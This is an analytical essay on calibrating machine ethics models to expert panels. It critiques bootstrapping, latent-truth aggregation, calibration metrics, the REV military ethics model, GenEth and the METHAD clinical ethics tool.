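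Re measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome, and Rs measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's judgements. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C measures any valid insight the judge has that no linear formula captures. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula fitted to the psychologist's judgements therefore has an accuracy of 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist lost about 0.07 of this by departing from that formula and regained about 0.05 through insight it missed.

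The average of the 29 psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a model of that average did no better, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the model had little left to remove. A designer who fits a model to the mean of a large panel should not expect a further gain from bootstrapping.

Dawes tested whether the judges' weights improved prediction. Across five sets of data, random weights with the right sign did about as well as models of the judges, and equal weights did better every time. In one set, 80 students predicted other students' grades. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average, models of the students at 0.50, random weights at 0.51 and equal weights at 0.60. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which features matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. Reed and colleagues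 cite this work in support of their linear formula, but it is awkward support for calibration, which is supposed to learn the weights from the experts.

The advantage of models over judges has held up in larger reviews. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 task settings and found an average accuracy of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of them. The published version (2008) covers 249 settings. The 2007 analysis excluded studies with no outcome data and studies that measured one person's judgements against other people's, whereas an ethical model fitted to a panel has to rely entirely on other people's judgements.

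*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) includes four tasks where the standard was itself a judgement, such as rating the severity of heart failure against a single physician's opinion. In the 33 tasks with an objective outcome, models beat judges by 0.08 on average (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14). In the four judgement tasks, the gain was 0.03, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.25, which is too wide to show whether bootstrapping helped or hurt. Models also had a smaller advantage over experts (0.03) than over novices (0.12).

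Goldberg meant the method for situations where nobody knows the outcomes. He tested it where they were known and reasoned that the result should carry over. This reasoning has some merit, because random error lowers accuracy whatever the target is. But removing the error helps only if the expert's usual policy tends towards the right answer, so that G is positive, and if departures from that policy are mostly error. Goldberg could check both conditions against the diagnoses. In ethics, nobody can measure G or C without already knowing the right answers. A model of a biased expert repeats the bias in every case. Some departures from the formula will also be good judgement, as when the doctors in case F respected a refusal because so little was at stake.

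Bootstrapping also estimates one person's policy by filtering out the inconsistency in their judgements, whereas the weights of 2 and 2 in the divided hospital do not match any doctor's policy, even with inconsistency removed.

### Models that infer a hidden true answer

Another way to handle disagreement is to assume that each case has one true answer, which the raters report with varying accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to handle errors in patient records. It estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true response. The user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, calls it a noisy-measurement model, in which raters are like imperfect instruments that all measure the same thing.

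The method starts with a guess at the true answers, usually based on the votes. It estimates each rater's accuracy from that guess, uses those accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. When the disagreements really are mistakes, this can work better than a simple majority vote, because it gives careful raters more weight than careless ones.

Stable differences have a very different effect. Suppose ten experts each answer 100 yes-or-no cases. They all agree on 50, and split six to four on the rest, always with the same people on each side. A simplified version of the method gives each rater a single accuracy and treats both answers as equally likely in advance. It proceeds as follows:

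1. In each disputed case, the vote gives the majority's answer a 60% chance of being true.
2. Each of the six should then be right in about 80 cases (the 50 agreed ones plus 60% of the others), and each of the four in about 70.
3. Combining the votes with these accuracies gives odds of (0.8/0.2)⁶ × (0.3/0.7)⁴, or about 138 to 1, in favour of the majority's answer. Its probability rises from 60% to 99%.
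4. With the new probability, the estimated accuracy of the six is almost 100% and that of the four is about 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

After that, the votes of the four raters in the minority count for almost nothing, although nobody has given a reason to think they are mistaken. The confidence in the majority comes from treating the six as independent witnesses, but they agree because they share the same weights. The votes also fit the opposite interpretation, that the four are right and the six are guessing. That interpretation has a far lower likelihood only because it treats six raters as guessers instead of four.

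The assumption of a single true answer is usually reasonable for patient records, but in ethics it is part of what is in dispute, and the method cannot test it. Designers can also introduce the assumption before they fit a model, by the way they screen raters. Lourie and colleagues used a program called MACE to screen the crowd workers who compared pairs of actions. MACE scores raters' reliability by how far they agree with others. Such screening excludes careless workers, but it may also exclude careful ones with unusual moral views, which would make the remaining raters seem more united than the population is.

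### Probability calibration when the raters disagree

Researchers usually test probability calibration by grouping a model's answers by stated probability and checking how often the answers in each group are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of correct answers. When there is no independent right answer, researchers generally count the majority's answer as correct.

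Baan and colleagues show that measuring calibration against the majority vote penalises a model for describing disagreement accurately. Suppose 60% of experts favour treatment in each of a group of cases, and a model correctly gives "treat" a probability of 60% every time. The majority always favours treatment, so the model is scored as right in 100% of cases with a confidence of only 60%, an error of 40 points. The error would fall to zero only if the model gave "treat" a probability of 100%, which would hide the disagreement.

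They demonstrated the problem on a dataset in which 100 people judged, for each item, whether one sentence follows from another. A perfect predictor of the vote shares had an expected calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, a language model that predicted the shares much less well, had an error of only 0.14. A standard adjustment called temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme together, cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03. But the average distance between its probabilities and the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and the two nearly matched on fewer items than before.

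Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model's probabilities with the full spread of votes on each case. For example, the measures could compare a panel's 47/35/18 split with a model's probabilities of 60/30/10.

- The ranking score checks whether the model puts the answers in the same order as the panel, which it does here.
- The entropy error compares how evenly the probabilities and the votes are spread. The model's are more concentrated, so it understates the division.
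- The distribution error is half the sum of the absolute differences, (13 + 5 + 8) / 2, or 13 percentage points.

To set a benchmark for distribution error, they drew 20 of the 100 raters at random and measured how far this sample's votes were from the full panel's. RoBERTa's error was much larger, with or without the adjustment.

These measures need many ratings per case, which few expert panels provide, and they do not separate disagreement from random error. A 70% share could mean that seven in ten experts firmly favour treatment, or that all of them waver and choose it 70% of the time. In the kidney study, random error made up about two-fifths of the disagreement on the most divisive choices, and a model with a distribution error of zero would reproduce this error along with the rest of the disagreement.

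Lourie and colleagues offer a different solution, in which the model expresses two kinds of uncertainty separately. A stated probability of 50% could mean an even chance that everyone will give a particular answer, or certainty that half of them will. Their model therefore estimates how likely each possible vote share is, as do some of the models fitted to vote shares. A designer can use these estimates to calculate both the expected share of experts who favour treatment, say 60%, and the probability that a majority favour it, say 90%. The usual test is appropriate for the probability of a majority, because a majority should then favour treatment in nine out of ten such cases. The expected share needs to be compared with the votes themselves.

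## A military ethics model fitted to 86 experts

Reed and colleagues ran into most of these problems when they calibrated the Relative Ethical Violation (REV) model, which compares two military actions and recommends the one that violates ethical principles less. Their main result is that the model agreed with a panel of 86 experts more often than the experts agreed with one another. The experts were so divided that a model could achieve this just by giving their most common answers.

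### The Metric of Evil

The REV model grew out of an earlier attempt with a blunter name. The US Army wanted a tool that would tell commanders which of two actions was the lesser evil, and it funded a university team in Alabama to build one. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, describe the result. The Metric of Evil treats evil as intended or foreseeable harm and adds up an action's consequences:

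E = Σ wᵢ × nᵢ^D × mᵢ^F.

Here nᵢ is the amount of one kind of harm, such as the number of civilians killed, wᵢ is the weight given to that kind of harm, and mᵢ depends on whether the harm was intended, foreseen or neither. F controls how much intention matters, and D controls how much each additional harm matters. If D is 1, a hundred deaths count a hundred times as much as one, and if D is 0.5, they count only ten times as much.

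The designers listed 27 kinds of harm, from deaths and injuries to unemployment, ruined cultural buildings and broken treaties. They asked 35 experts to compare the actions of different groups in four historical cases, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the American operation in Afghanistan. Twenty of the experts were Army personnel, and the rest were religious professionals or professors. The designers adjusted the model's weights until its agreement with the experts stopped improving.

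The best-fitting weights were 90% for non-combatants killed, 7% for non-combatants captured or missing, and 3% for enemy soldiers captured or missing. The other 24 harms had no weight, so the model gave some weight to a captured enemy soldier and none to a wounded civilian. Probably none of the experts held that view. A version that kept all 27 harms, with 30% of the weight on non-combatants killed, matched the experts less well.

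Four cases are far too few to separate the effects of 27 harms. If civilian deaths are high in the same cases as injuries and ruined buildings, a model can give all the weight to deaths without fitting any worse. Reed and Jones leave open whether the dominance of civilian deaths holds generally or is an artefact of the cases and the small sample, and say that the data do not support strong generalisations.

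The model did well despite these strange weights. According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's project page, *Metric of Evil*, the designers compared four versions with 50 human raters and 12 random ones, and the best version agreed with the experts about as well as each group of humans did. A good agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a model weighs things as experts do.

Reed and colleagues were also dissatisfied with this result, because they thought a list of consequences left out much of what people consider. They cited a participant who had asked how many casualties could be justified to promote democracy, communism or a warlord's power. They replaced the consequences with principles.

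### Four principles and six dilemmas

They took candidate principles from four sources: the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, the four principles of biomedical ethics, an American handbook on the law of armed conflict, and the Catholic Catechism's account of just war. A principle earned one point for appearing in either of the first two sources and two points for appearing in either of the others, which deal specifically with war. Four principles earned more than half of the six possible points:

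- **Civilian harm** (6 points): avoid harming civilians, especially intentionally.
- **Proportionality** (5 points): do not cause damage far in excess of what the aggressor caused.
- **Necessity** (4 points): act only if the action is militarily necessary and peaceful attempts have failed.
- **Prospect of success** (4 points): do not inflict harm for a lost cause.

Some principles are in the model only because of the double points. If all four sources had counted equally, only civilian harm and proportionality would have passed the halfway mark. Avoiding harm to combatants earned two points and was left out, so soldiers' deaths count in the model only if someone classes them as violating another principle. The model's proportionality principle also differs from the legal one in the experiment on civilian deaths, which compares civilian harm with military value.

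For two actions A and B, the model calculates

ΔV = Σ (vBⱼ − vAⱼ) × wⱼ,

where vAⱼ and vBⱼ are the extent to which each action violates principle j, and wⱼ is that principle's weight. A positive total means that B is worse, so the model should recommend A. The article prints the rule the other way round, which would recommend the worse action and is presumably a misprint.

Each of the six scenarios sets one principle against another, which covers every possible pair.

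| Scenario | Action A (principle violated) | Action B (principle violated) |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine blockade | End the blockade (civilian harm) | Continue it (necessity) |
| Border encroachment | Ground assault (civilian harm) | Air strike (proportionality) |
| Stabilisation | Urban sweep (civilian harm) | Rural patrols (prospect of success) |
| Archipelago | Sink an escorting warship (necessity) | Sink a transport (proportionality) |
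| Last-ditch offensive | Surrender (necessity) | Counter-offensive (prospect of success) |
| Captured ship's crew | Military rescue (proportionality) | Seize a ship and negotiate (prospect of success) |

All six scenarios are based on real events. The border scenario draws on the dispute over Kashmir. Troops from the fictional country of Purple have occupied a village in a province held by Green, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Green can retake the village with a ground assault, which would cause about 700 civilian and 65 military casualties, or force Purple to retreat by bombing a base across the border. The air strike would cause no civilian casualties but about 5,000 military ones, mostly among Purple's troops, and Purple would probably see it as a dangerous escalation.

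The designers recorded the ground assault as a violation of the civilian-harm principle and the air strike as a violation of proportionality. They could have coded both options differently, since seven hundred civilian casualties might seem disproportionate for one village, and escalation between nuclear powers also endangers civilians. The experts never saw the coding, so an expert who rejected the air strike for fear of a nuclear war counts in the fit as someone who put proportionality above the civilian-harm principle.

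### The panel and the search for weights

The researchers contacted more than 1,000 people directly, asked experts to forward the invitation, and received 141 responses. An online survey presented the scenarios, and the two actions within each, in random order. Participants could say that either action was "clearly" or "somewhat" preferable, or that neither was.

Participants classified their own expertise at the end. The 51 military experts chose a description that covered government civilians as well as anyone with military training or experience. The 35 humanities experts chose one that included religious leaders, counsellors, social workers and holders of advanced degrees in fields from philosophy to sociology. The other 55 participants said neither description fitted them. The two expert categories are broad enough to include people who have never studied the ethics of war or taken part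 in a decision about an attack. Among participants who gave some information about themselves, only 18% reported combat experience.

To score a set of weights, a program randomly split the 86 experts into two groups of 43. It used one group as the standard and compared it with the other 43 experts, the non-experts, the models, and 1,000 raters who picked one of the five answers at random. Two raters agreed on a scenario if they preferred the same action, however strongly, or if both chose "neither". The program repeated the split at least 300 times and averaged the results.

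The researchers first tested every combination of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the four weights, 625 sets in all. They then tried about 100 small random variations on the best set, with 1,000 splits each, and stopped when the improvement from one step to the next fell below 0.0001. The final weights were 1.00 for civilian harm, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for prospect of success.

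If each violation counts as 1, these weights give ΔV = (0 − 1) × 1.00 + (1 − 0) × 0.25 = −0.75 in the border scenario. The total is negative, so the model recommends the air strike. It also recommends action B in the other five scenarios.

The researchers also tested two variants of the model, one with equal weights and one that considered only civilian harm, and recalibrated the Metric of Evil to the new survey. The recalibrated Metric put 51% of its weight on civilian casualties and about 40% on the destruction of friendly utilities, which had no weight in the first study. The formula's structure was the same, but different experts and cases produced very different weights.

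### How little the experts agreed

Reed and colleagues report their results as gammas. The agreement rates below are calculated from these as (1 + γ)/2 and do not appear in the article.

| Rater | Gamma | Agreement rate with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| REV model, calibrated | −0.0650 | 46.8% |
| Metric of Evil, recalibrated | −0.2442 | 37.8% |
| Military experts | −0.2455 | 37.7% |
| All experts | −0.2515 | 37.4% |
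| Non-experts | −0.2589 | 37.1% |
| Humanities experts | −0.2603 | 37.0% |
| Random raters | −0.2727 | 36.4% |
| REV model, civilian harm only | −0.3783 | 31.1% |
| REV model, equal weights | −0.6438 | 17.8% |

The experts agreed with one another only one percentage point more often than random raters agreed with them. The calibrated model agreed with the experts more often than any group of people did, but still less than half the time.

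The article does not report how the experts' answers split in each scenario, but the average split can be worked out from the scores. If every violation counts as 1, the equal-weights variant finds a tie in all six scenarios and always answers "neither", so its score implies that about 18% of the experts' answers were "neither". The calibrated model always chooses B, and its score implies that about 47% of the answers favoured B. The remaining 35% favoured A.

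The reconstruction can be checked against other scores in the table, which were not used to make it. A random rater chooses A 40% of the time, B 40% and "neither" 20%, because two of the five answers favour each action. The civilian-harm variant chooses B in the first three scenarios and "neither" in the rest.

| Rater compared with the experts | Expected if every scenario split 47/35/18 | Reported |
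|---|---|---|
| Another of the 86 experts | 36.9% | 37.4% |
| Random rater | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| REV model, civilian harm only | 32.3% | 31.1% |

The fit is close, and it suggests that the experts divided in much the same way in every scenario, because larger differences between scenarios would have made them agree with one another more. The same arithmetic gives a Fleiss' kappa of −0.003, which means the experts agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Knowing which scenario an expert was judging would therefore hardly have helped to predict the answer.

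The random raters were also an easy benchmark. They chose "neither", the answer that matches the fewest experts, slightly more often than the experts did. A coin toss between A and B would have matched the experts 41% of the time, which is more often than the experts matched one another or the recalibrated Metric of Evil matched them. Even a REV model with its ranking reversed, so that prospect of success mattered most and civilian harm least, would have scored 35%.

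The REV model's lead over the experts is what would be expected from giving a divided panel's most common answers. The agreement ceiling could be slightly higher than 47%, since A might have been the most common answer in one or two scenarios. But it could not be above about 49%, because scenarios that differed enough to raise it that far would also have made the experts agree with one another more than they did. The model therefore scored within about two points of the best that any set of answers could have achieved, by giving the more popular answer in most or all of six cases.

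### Why the survey cannot show how much each principle counts

The equal-weights score also implies that the model treats all violations as equally serious, because with equal weights it answers "neither" in every scenario. The description of the inputs supports this, since the researchers labelled each action with the principle it violates and mention no degree of violation. If so, the formula reduces in each scenario to one weight minus another, and the answer depends only on which is larger.

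The survey could therefore determine at most the order of the weights. Weights of 1.00, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.00 give the same six answers as 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, or as 1,000, 3, 2 and 1. Statisticians call the values of such weights unidentified, because all values that preserve the order fit equally well, however many experts answer these scenarios.

This makes the search look far less thorough. Four principles can be ranked in only 75 ways, even with ties, so the 625 sets of weights contained at most 75 different models. Five of the 625 sets put the principles in the winning order and would have tied for first place if the program had compared them all with the same experts. It used random splits, so their scores differed by chance. Judging by the spread the article reports, the same model's average over 1,000 splits would typically vary by about 0.0016 from run to run, which is 16 times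 the improvement at which the search stopped. The figure of 0.65 for necessity probably reflects which variation happened to get the most favourable splits.

Several of the article's conclusions depend on the sizes of the weights. Reed and colleagues say that prospect of success seemed relatively irrelevant to the experts, because its weight was zero, and they suggest replacing it with a principle that would have a positive weight. But a weight of 0.2 would have produced identical answers, so the survey shows only that prospect of success came last in the best-fitting order.

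They also conclude that civilian harm no longer overshadowed the other principles, as it had in the Metric of Evil. The weights cannot show this, since weights of 1,000, 3, 2 and 1 would fit just as well. The low score of the civilian-harm variant doesn't show it either, because that variant lost most of its points by answering "neither" in three scenarios where civilian harm was not at issue. A model that gave civilian harm absolute priority and used the other principles only to break ties would have scored exactly as well as the calibrated one.

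The experts' own answers support the conclusion better. If "neither" was about equally common in every scenario, only about 44% of the experts chose the action that spared civilians in the first three scenarios, and a little under 40% chose the action that harmed civilians. Many of these experts evidently did not treat civilian harm as decisive.

If a commander used the model on a new problem, its recommendation could depend on the sizes of the weights, which the survey does not identify. Suppose one action harms civilians, and the other is both unnecessary and disproportionate. With the published weights, the first action scores 1.00 and the second scores 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.90, so the model recommends the second. With weights of 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, which were also among the 625 sets, the second action scores 1.25 and the model recommends the first. The survey gives no reason to prefer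 either recommendation.

Better scenarios could have fixed this. If some actions had violated two principles at once, or one slightly and another severely, the experts' choices would have limited the ratios between the weights. The survey did collect some information about the gaps between weights, because experts could say whether an action was "clearly" or only "somewhat" preferable, and a large gap should produce more "clearly" answers. But the scoring rule discarded this information by treating both answers as the same.

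### How demanding the test was

The researchers used the same six scenarios to choose the weights and to measure the model's performance, so the 47% does not measure performance on held-out cases. With so few scenarios, a good fit was almost guaranteed. Whatever the majority had preferred in each scenario, some ranking of the four principles would have matched at least five of the six.

The researchers could have run a small test of the model on held-out scenarios. If most experts rank civilian harm above necessity and necessity above proportionality, a consistent ranking predicts that most will put civilian harm above proportionality when the two conflict, as they do in the border scenario. The researchers could have fitted the model to the other five scenarios and checked that prediction. They could have tested two more scenarios the same way. The remaining three compare neighbours in the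 ranking, so the other five scenarios would not have been enough to predict the answer.

The article lists the four principles "in order of conjectured importance", and the calibration put them in the same order, which counts in the model's favour. If the researchers settled on their conjecture before they saw the answers, it was a successful prediction that had a one in 24 chance of being right by luck. The match also means that the survey changed none of the model's recommendations, because the designers' own ranking would have produced the same six answers without calibration.

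The article's significance tests add little. They treat the 1,000 random splits as the sample, although every split reshuffles the same 86 experts. More splits shrink the margin of error without adding any opinions, so with enough splits even a trivial difference will count as significant. In these tests, the human groups' advantage over random raters is significant at p < 0.001. If the sample size is the number of experts, the advantage of the experts as a whole is only about 1.6 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Even this overstates the evidence, because it ignores that the experts also make up the standard.

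The REV model's nine-point lead over the experts is large enough that it would probably hold with a new panel drawn from the same population. Resampling the experts cannot show whether it would hold with new scenarios.

The study also provides little evidence about the value of expertise. Non-experts matched the panel almost exactly as often as its own members did. They matched it slightly more often than the humanities experts did, though the article's own test found no significant difference between non-experts and humanities experts. Training may make little difference to such choices, but the panel's members had classified themselves, so people with real expertise may also have been a small part of it. The proportionality experiment, which recruited academic specialists and officers, did find differences between experts and lay people.

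### The authors' defence

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that a panel this divided makes it hard for any rater to reach a gamma above zero. They are right, since the agreement ceiling was probably below 50%. They attribute the lack of consensus to the scenarios, which they designed to be difficult. In their view, people reveal how they trade principles off against one another only when a dilemma forces them to.

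This is a reasonable way to design a survey. The scores are low because the scenarios are difficult, but that does not make them more informative. The experts chose B four times for every three times they chose A, and the model describes that tendency correctly. This is a much smaller achievement than replicating the trade-offs that military and humanities experts make, which is the article's main finding.

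The article also says that it does not try to model the experts' thought processes, yet it suggests that the weights arguably encode, in abstract form, considerations in the raters' minds. In the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Reed earns first UAH modeling and simulation program doctorate* (2013), Reed says that the model is meant to capture how people make ethical trade-offs. The disclaimer is the safer position, because the weights describe at most a ranking that fits the panel's combined answers, and the published results don't show how many individual experts followed that ranking across all six scenarios.

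One participant said that struggling to balance ethics with experience and opinion had produced "a general central tendency" in the answers. If others felt the same, some of the "neither" and "somewhat" answers express doubt about the case rather than a judgement that the two actions are equally bad. Another participant could often think of much better options than the two offered. The researchers suggest letting future raters choose from more than two actions or construct their own.

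They also propose letting the weights vary with the situation, since self-defence may matter more than justice in one conflict and less in another. They consider this possibly one of the most important philosophical questions about the model, but expect it would be very difficult to define the types of situation and set weights for each. The six scenarios could not show whether varying the weights helps, because the model was already within about two points of the ceiling, and even a separate set of weights for every scenario could have gained no more than that. A model with separate weights for every scenario would only record the panel's most common answer to each, and no one could apply it to a new case without first deciding which scenario the case most resembled.

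### Warnings about misuse

The designers of the Metric of Evil built it into prototype software but declined to call it suitable for practical use. Reed and Jones explain why, and most of their reasons apply equally to the REV model.

Both models only compare actions, so their output does not show whether the less evil action is still wrong. Reed and Jones suggest adding benchmark cases that experts agree are permissible or impermissible. Any action less evil than a permissible benchmark would be permissible, and any action at least as evil as an impermissible one would be impermissible. However, the published REV results do not indicate such agreement on any of the six scenarios.

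The answers also depend on the morality of whoever supplied the ratings and on how an analyst classifies the inputs. An analyst who wants to approve an attack could record a harm as unintended, consciously or not, and then cite the result as independent support. The REV model depends even more on such classifications, because its inputs are judgements about which principles an action violates. Reed and Jones make the same objection to a medical-ethics program that takes the same kind of input.

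Another weakness is that the Metric of Evil gives no reasons for its answers, so sceptical commanders are likely to ignore it and credulous ones cannot tell when it is wrong. The designers had learned from a hospital staffing tool that users tend to treat a simple "go" or "no-go" as certain. Reed and Jones admit that they have no well-tested way to prevent this. They warn that a user who misunderstands the model, or follows it without independent ethical judgement, could use it to justify completely immoral actions.

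The REV model's decisions can at least be explained in terms that commanders know, for example that the model ranked civilian harm above proportionality. The published weight for civilian harm is four times the weight for proportionality, but this does not justify telling commanders that civilian harm counts four times as much.

Reed and colleagues themselves warn that someone could manipulate the weights to justify a questionable action. This is easier than they suggest, because the experts' judgements don't determine the sizes of the weights. When the choice is between harming civilians and taking an action that is both unnecessary and disproportionate, a planner could pick whichever weights favour the plan already chosen. Either set of weights would match the 86 experts equally well, so the planner could truthfully say that the model agrees with the experts more often than the experts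 agree with one another.

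## Models trained only on agreed cases or single verdicts

Reed and colleagues wrote scenarios hard enough to divide their panel, then fitted a model to the panel's judgements. Other designers remove the disagreement before fitting a model, either by training only on cases where ethicists agree or by recording one verdict per case and treating it as the answer.

### Rules learned from agreed cases

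Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began with MedEthEx (2006), a prototype for a single dilemma in which a competent patient refuses a beneficial treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or challenge it. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a successor that can handle many kinds of dilemma. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They expect this to rule out little, because they think people will agree more readily about how machines should treat humans than about how humans should treat one another.

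*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) starts from W. D. Ross's view that each duty is binding unless another outweighs it. Defenders of this view have no formula for deciding which duty takes precedence, but they maintain that the answer is obvious in particular cases. GenEth infers a formula from these obvious cases.

For each case, an ethicist scores both actions on every relevant duty, using positive whole numbers for satisfying the duty and negative ones for violating it. The program then subtracts the rejected action's scores from the preferred action's. Two of the Andersons' examples concern a car that can take over from its driver:

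| Situation | Preferred action | Avoiding collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver steers around an object into a clear lane | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 2. Driver keeps drifting out of lane, with nothing ahead | Take over | 0 | +2 | −2 |

Reversing the signs gives a rejected version of each case. GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples, to find a rule that covers every preferred version and no rejected one.

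1. It starts with a rule so loose that it covers everything: each difference must be at least −2.
2. For situation 1, it raises the autonomy threshold to −1. The rule still covers the preferred version (+2) but no longer covers the rejected one (−2).
3. Situation 2 breaks this rule in two ways. The preferred version scores −2 on autonomy, so the rule wrongly excludes it. The rejected version scores +2 on autonomy, so the rule wrongly covers it.
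4. The program therefore raises the lane threshold to −1 as well, which excludes the rejected version, and adds a second clause to cover the preferred one. One action is now preferable to another if the lane and autonomy differences are both at least −1, or if the lane difference is at least 1.

In plain words, the car should leave the driver in control unless taking over would keep it in its lane better. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale.

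Rules like these can fit verdicts that weights cannot. In the hospital example, "treat if the harm score is at least 2" gives the majority's answer in all six cases, including B and F, which no pair of weights could satisfy together. The Andersons chose rules partly because they had proved in 2006 that linear weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. Their own driving example, with six cases and five duties, doesn't need rules, though. Weights of 2 for staying in lane and for preventing harm to people, and 1 for each of the other three duties, give the right answer in every case.

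A rule that fits every agreed case can still fail badly on a new one. The rule that GenEth learned from the six driving cases has five clauses, and an action counts as preferable if it satisfies any one of them. One clause requires only that the action be better at preventing harm to people, and another only that it be better at staying in lane. Suppose a driver is about to hit a pedestrian, and the car could take over and steer into an empty lane. Taking over satisfies the harm clause, and leaving the driver in control satisfies the lane clause. Each action therefore counts as preferable to the other, which in the Andersons' scheme makes them equally good. The Andersons acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything and expect more cases to refine the rule. Adding this case would fix the error, but it can be added only because everyone already knows the right answer.

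### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons compared its answers with those of five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. They call this an Ethical Turing Test. It had 28 multiple-choice questions on four topics: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or about 88%.

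About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, so the overall agreement rate is not a score on held-out cases. The ethicist on the project agreed with the system every time. Of the other four, two disagreed with it on three questions each, one on four and one on seven. Without the project's ethicist, the agreement rate is 95 out of 112, or 85%.

The Andersons stress that the system never contradicted a majority. All five ethicists agreed with it on 17 questions, and most of them did on the other 11. The Andersons conclude that there was a consensus on all 28. Because the system always gave the panel's most common answer, its 88% agreement was the highest possible for this panel. Assuming that each question had two options, any two ethicists agreed with each other on 80% of the questions on average.

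Some of these majorities were too narrow to call a consensus. The 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 questions, with no more than two on any one, so six questions must have split three to two. The project's ethicist gave the same answer as the system on all six, which means the four outside ethicists were evenly divided on six of the 28 questions. By the Andersons' own premise, a machine should not be deciding such cases.

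The most disputed topic was whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. The Andersons reply that this topic is ethically sensitive, so an autonomous system is less likely to work in that area, and that agreement was clearer on the other three topics. They also believe that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would raise the score. It might, but it would also steer the ethicists towards the features the system uses and make it harder to discover whether they care about other features.

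### METHAD and its 69 cases

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) wanted to cover a much wider range of medical dilemmas, including ones with more controversial solutions. Their program, METHAD, advises whether a treatment should go ahead, based on the answers to up to 20 questions, such as how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life, how likely it is to do harm, whether the patient is capable of deciding, and how well a relative knows the patient's wishes.

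METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes, each standing for a named concept, joined by 54 weighted connections. At every step, each node multiplies the value of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds the results, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 using an S-shaped curve. Suppose, with invented weights, that capacity to decide adds 2 to the autonomy node's total and being an adult adds 1. A competent adult then gives that node a total of 3, which the standard logistic curve converts to 0.95. The autonomy node passes its value on to others, such as the one for following the patient's preference, and the process repeats until the values settle. The final output runs from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour), and 0.5 or above counts as a recommendation to treat.

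A genetic algorithm sets the weights. It starts with random sets of weights and keeps those whose outputs come closest to the labels. It then combines them into a new generation, with occasional random changes, and repeats the process until the results are good enough or stop improving.

Labelling was the hardest part for METHAD's designers. They used cases of the kind that clinical ethics committees consider, taken from published casebooks. They had rejected court rulings because what is legal is not always ethical, and public surveys because real cases contain too much detail for them. If the casebook suggested a solution, that became the label; otherwise, the team's own ethicists specified what committees would most likely decide. The designers wanted METHAD to reproduce the advice that committees typically give, and they do not regard the labels as objectively correct.

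To test it, they divided the cases into three parts, fitted the weights on two and tested on the third, then rotated the parts. They fitted ten models each time and averaged the results. METHAD agreed with the labels on 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases, and its outputs differed from the labels by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing. An output can count as a match even when it is further from its label than one that counts as an error, as with 0.55 against a label of 1 compared with 0.45 against a label of 0.6.

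| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Pregnancy, abortion and beginning of life | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |
| All | 69 | 75% |

The drop from 92% to 75% is unsurprising, since each training set held only about 46 of the original cases, fewer than the number of weights. The designers added copies of cases with a single value changed so that the algorithm could isolate the effect of each factor. These copies help with fitting but add no new evidence of what committees think.

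### The refusal cases

Early versions of METHAD erred seriously towards treating competent patients who had refused a highly beneficial treatment, such as a Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion. The outputs for these cases were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels. In most training cases where a treatment had large benefits and few risks, the patient also wanted it, so there were too few examples of autonomy overriding medical benefit. The designers added variations in which autonomy was decisive, and refusals became the type of case on which METHAD scores best.

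The repair worked because the designers knew the right answer, or at least one that most medical ethicists accept. If the question had divided ethicists, nobody could have said whether an output 0.3 above the label was an error in the model or in the label. The designers also added these cases in response to errors they had already seen, so the 92% for refusals does not come from a fully independent test.

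ChatGPT made a similar mistake in a 2023 test discussed in Meier (2026), *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*. In the test case, a woman in labour refuses a caesarean section that doctors think she and the baby need. ChatGPT's answer implied that overriding her wishes to protect the baby was ethically equivalent to overriding them for her own good alone. The dilemma lies mostly in that difference, because only the baby's interests could justify overriding a competent refusal. But this is one case and an old chatbot, and Meier warns that one model's failings need not carry over to its successors.

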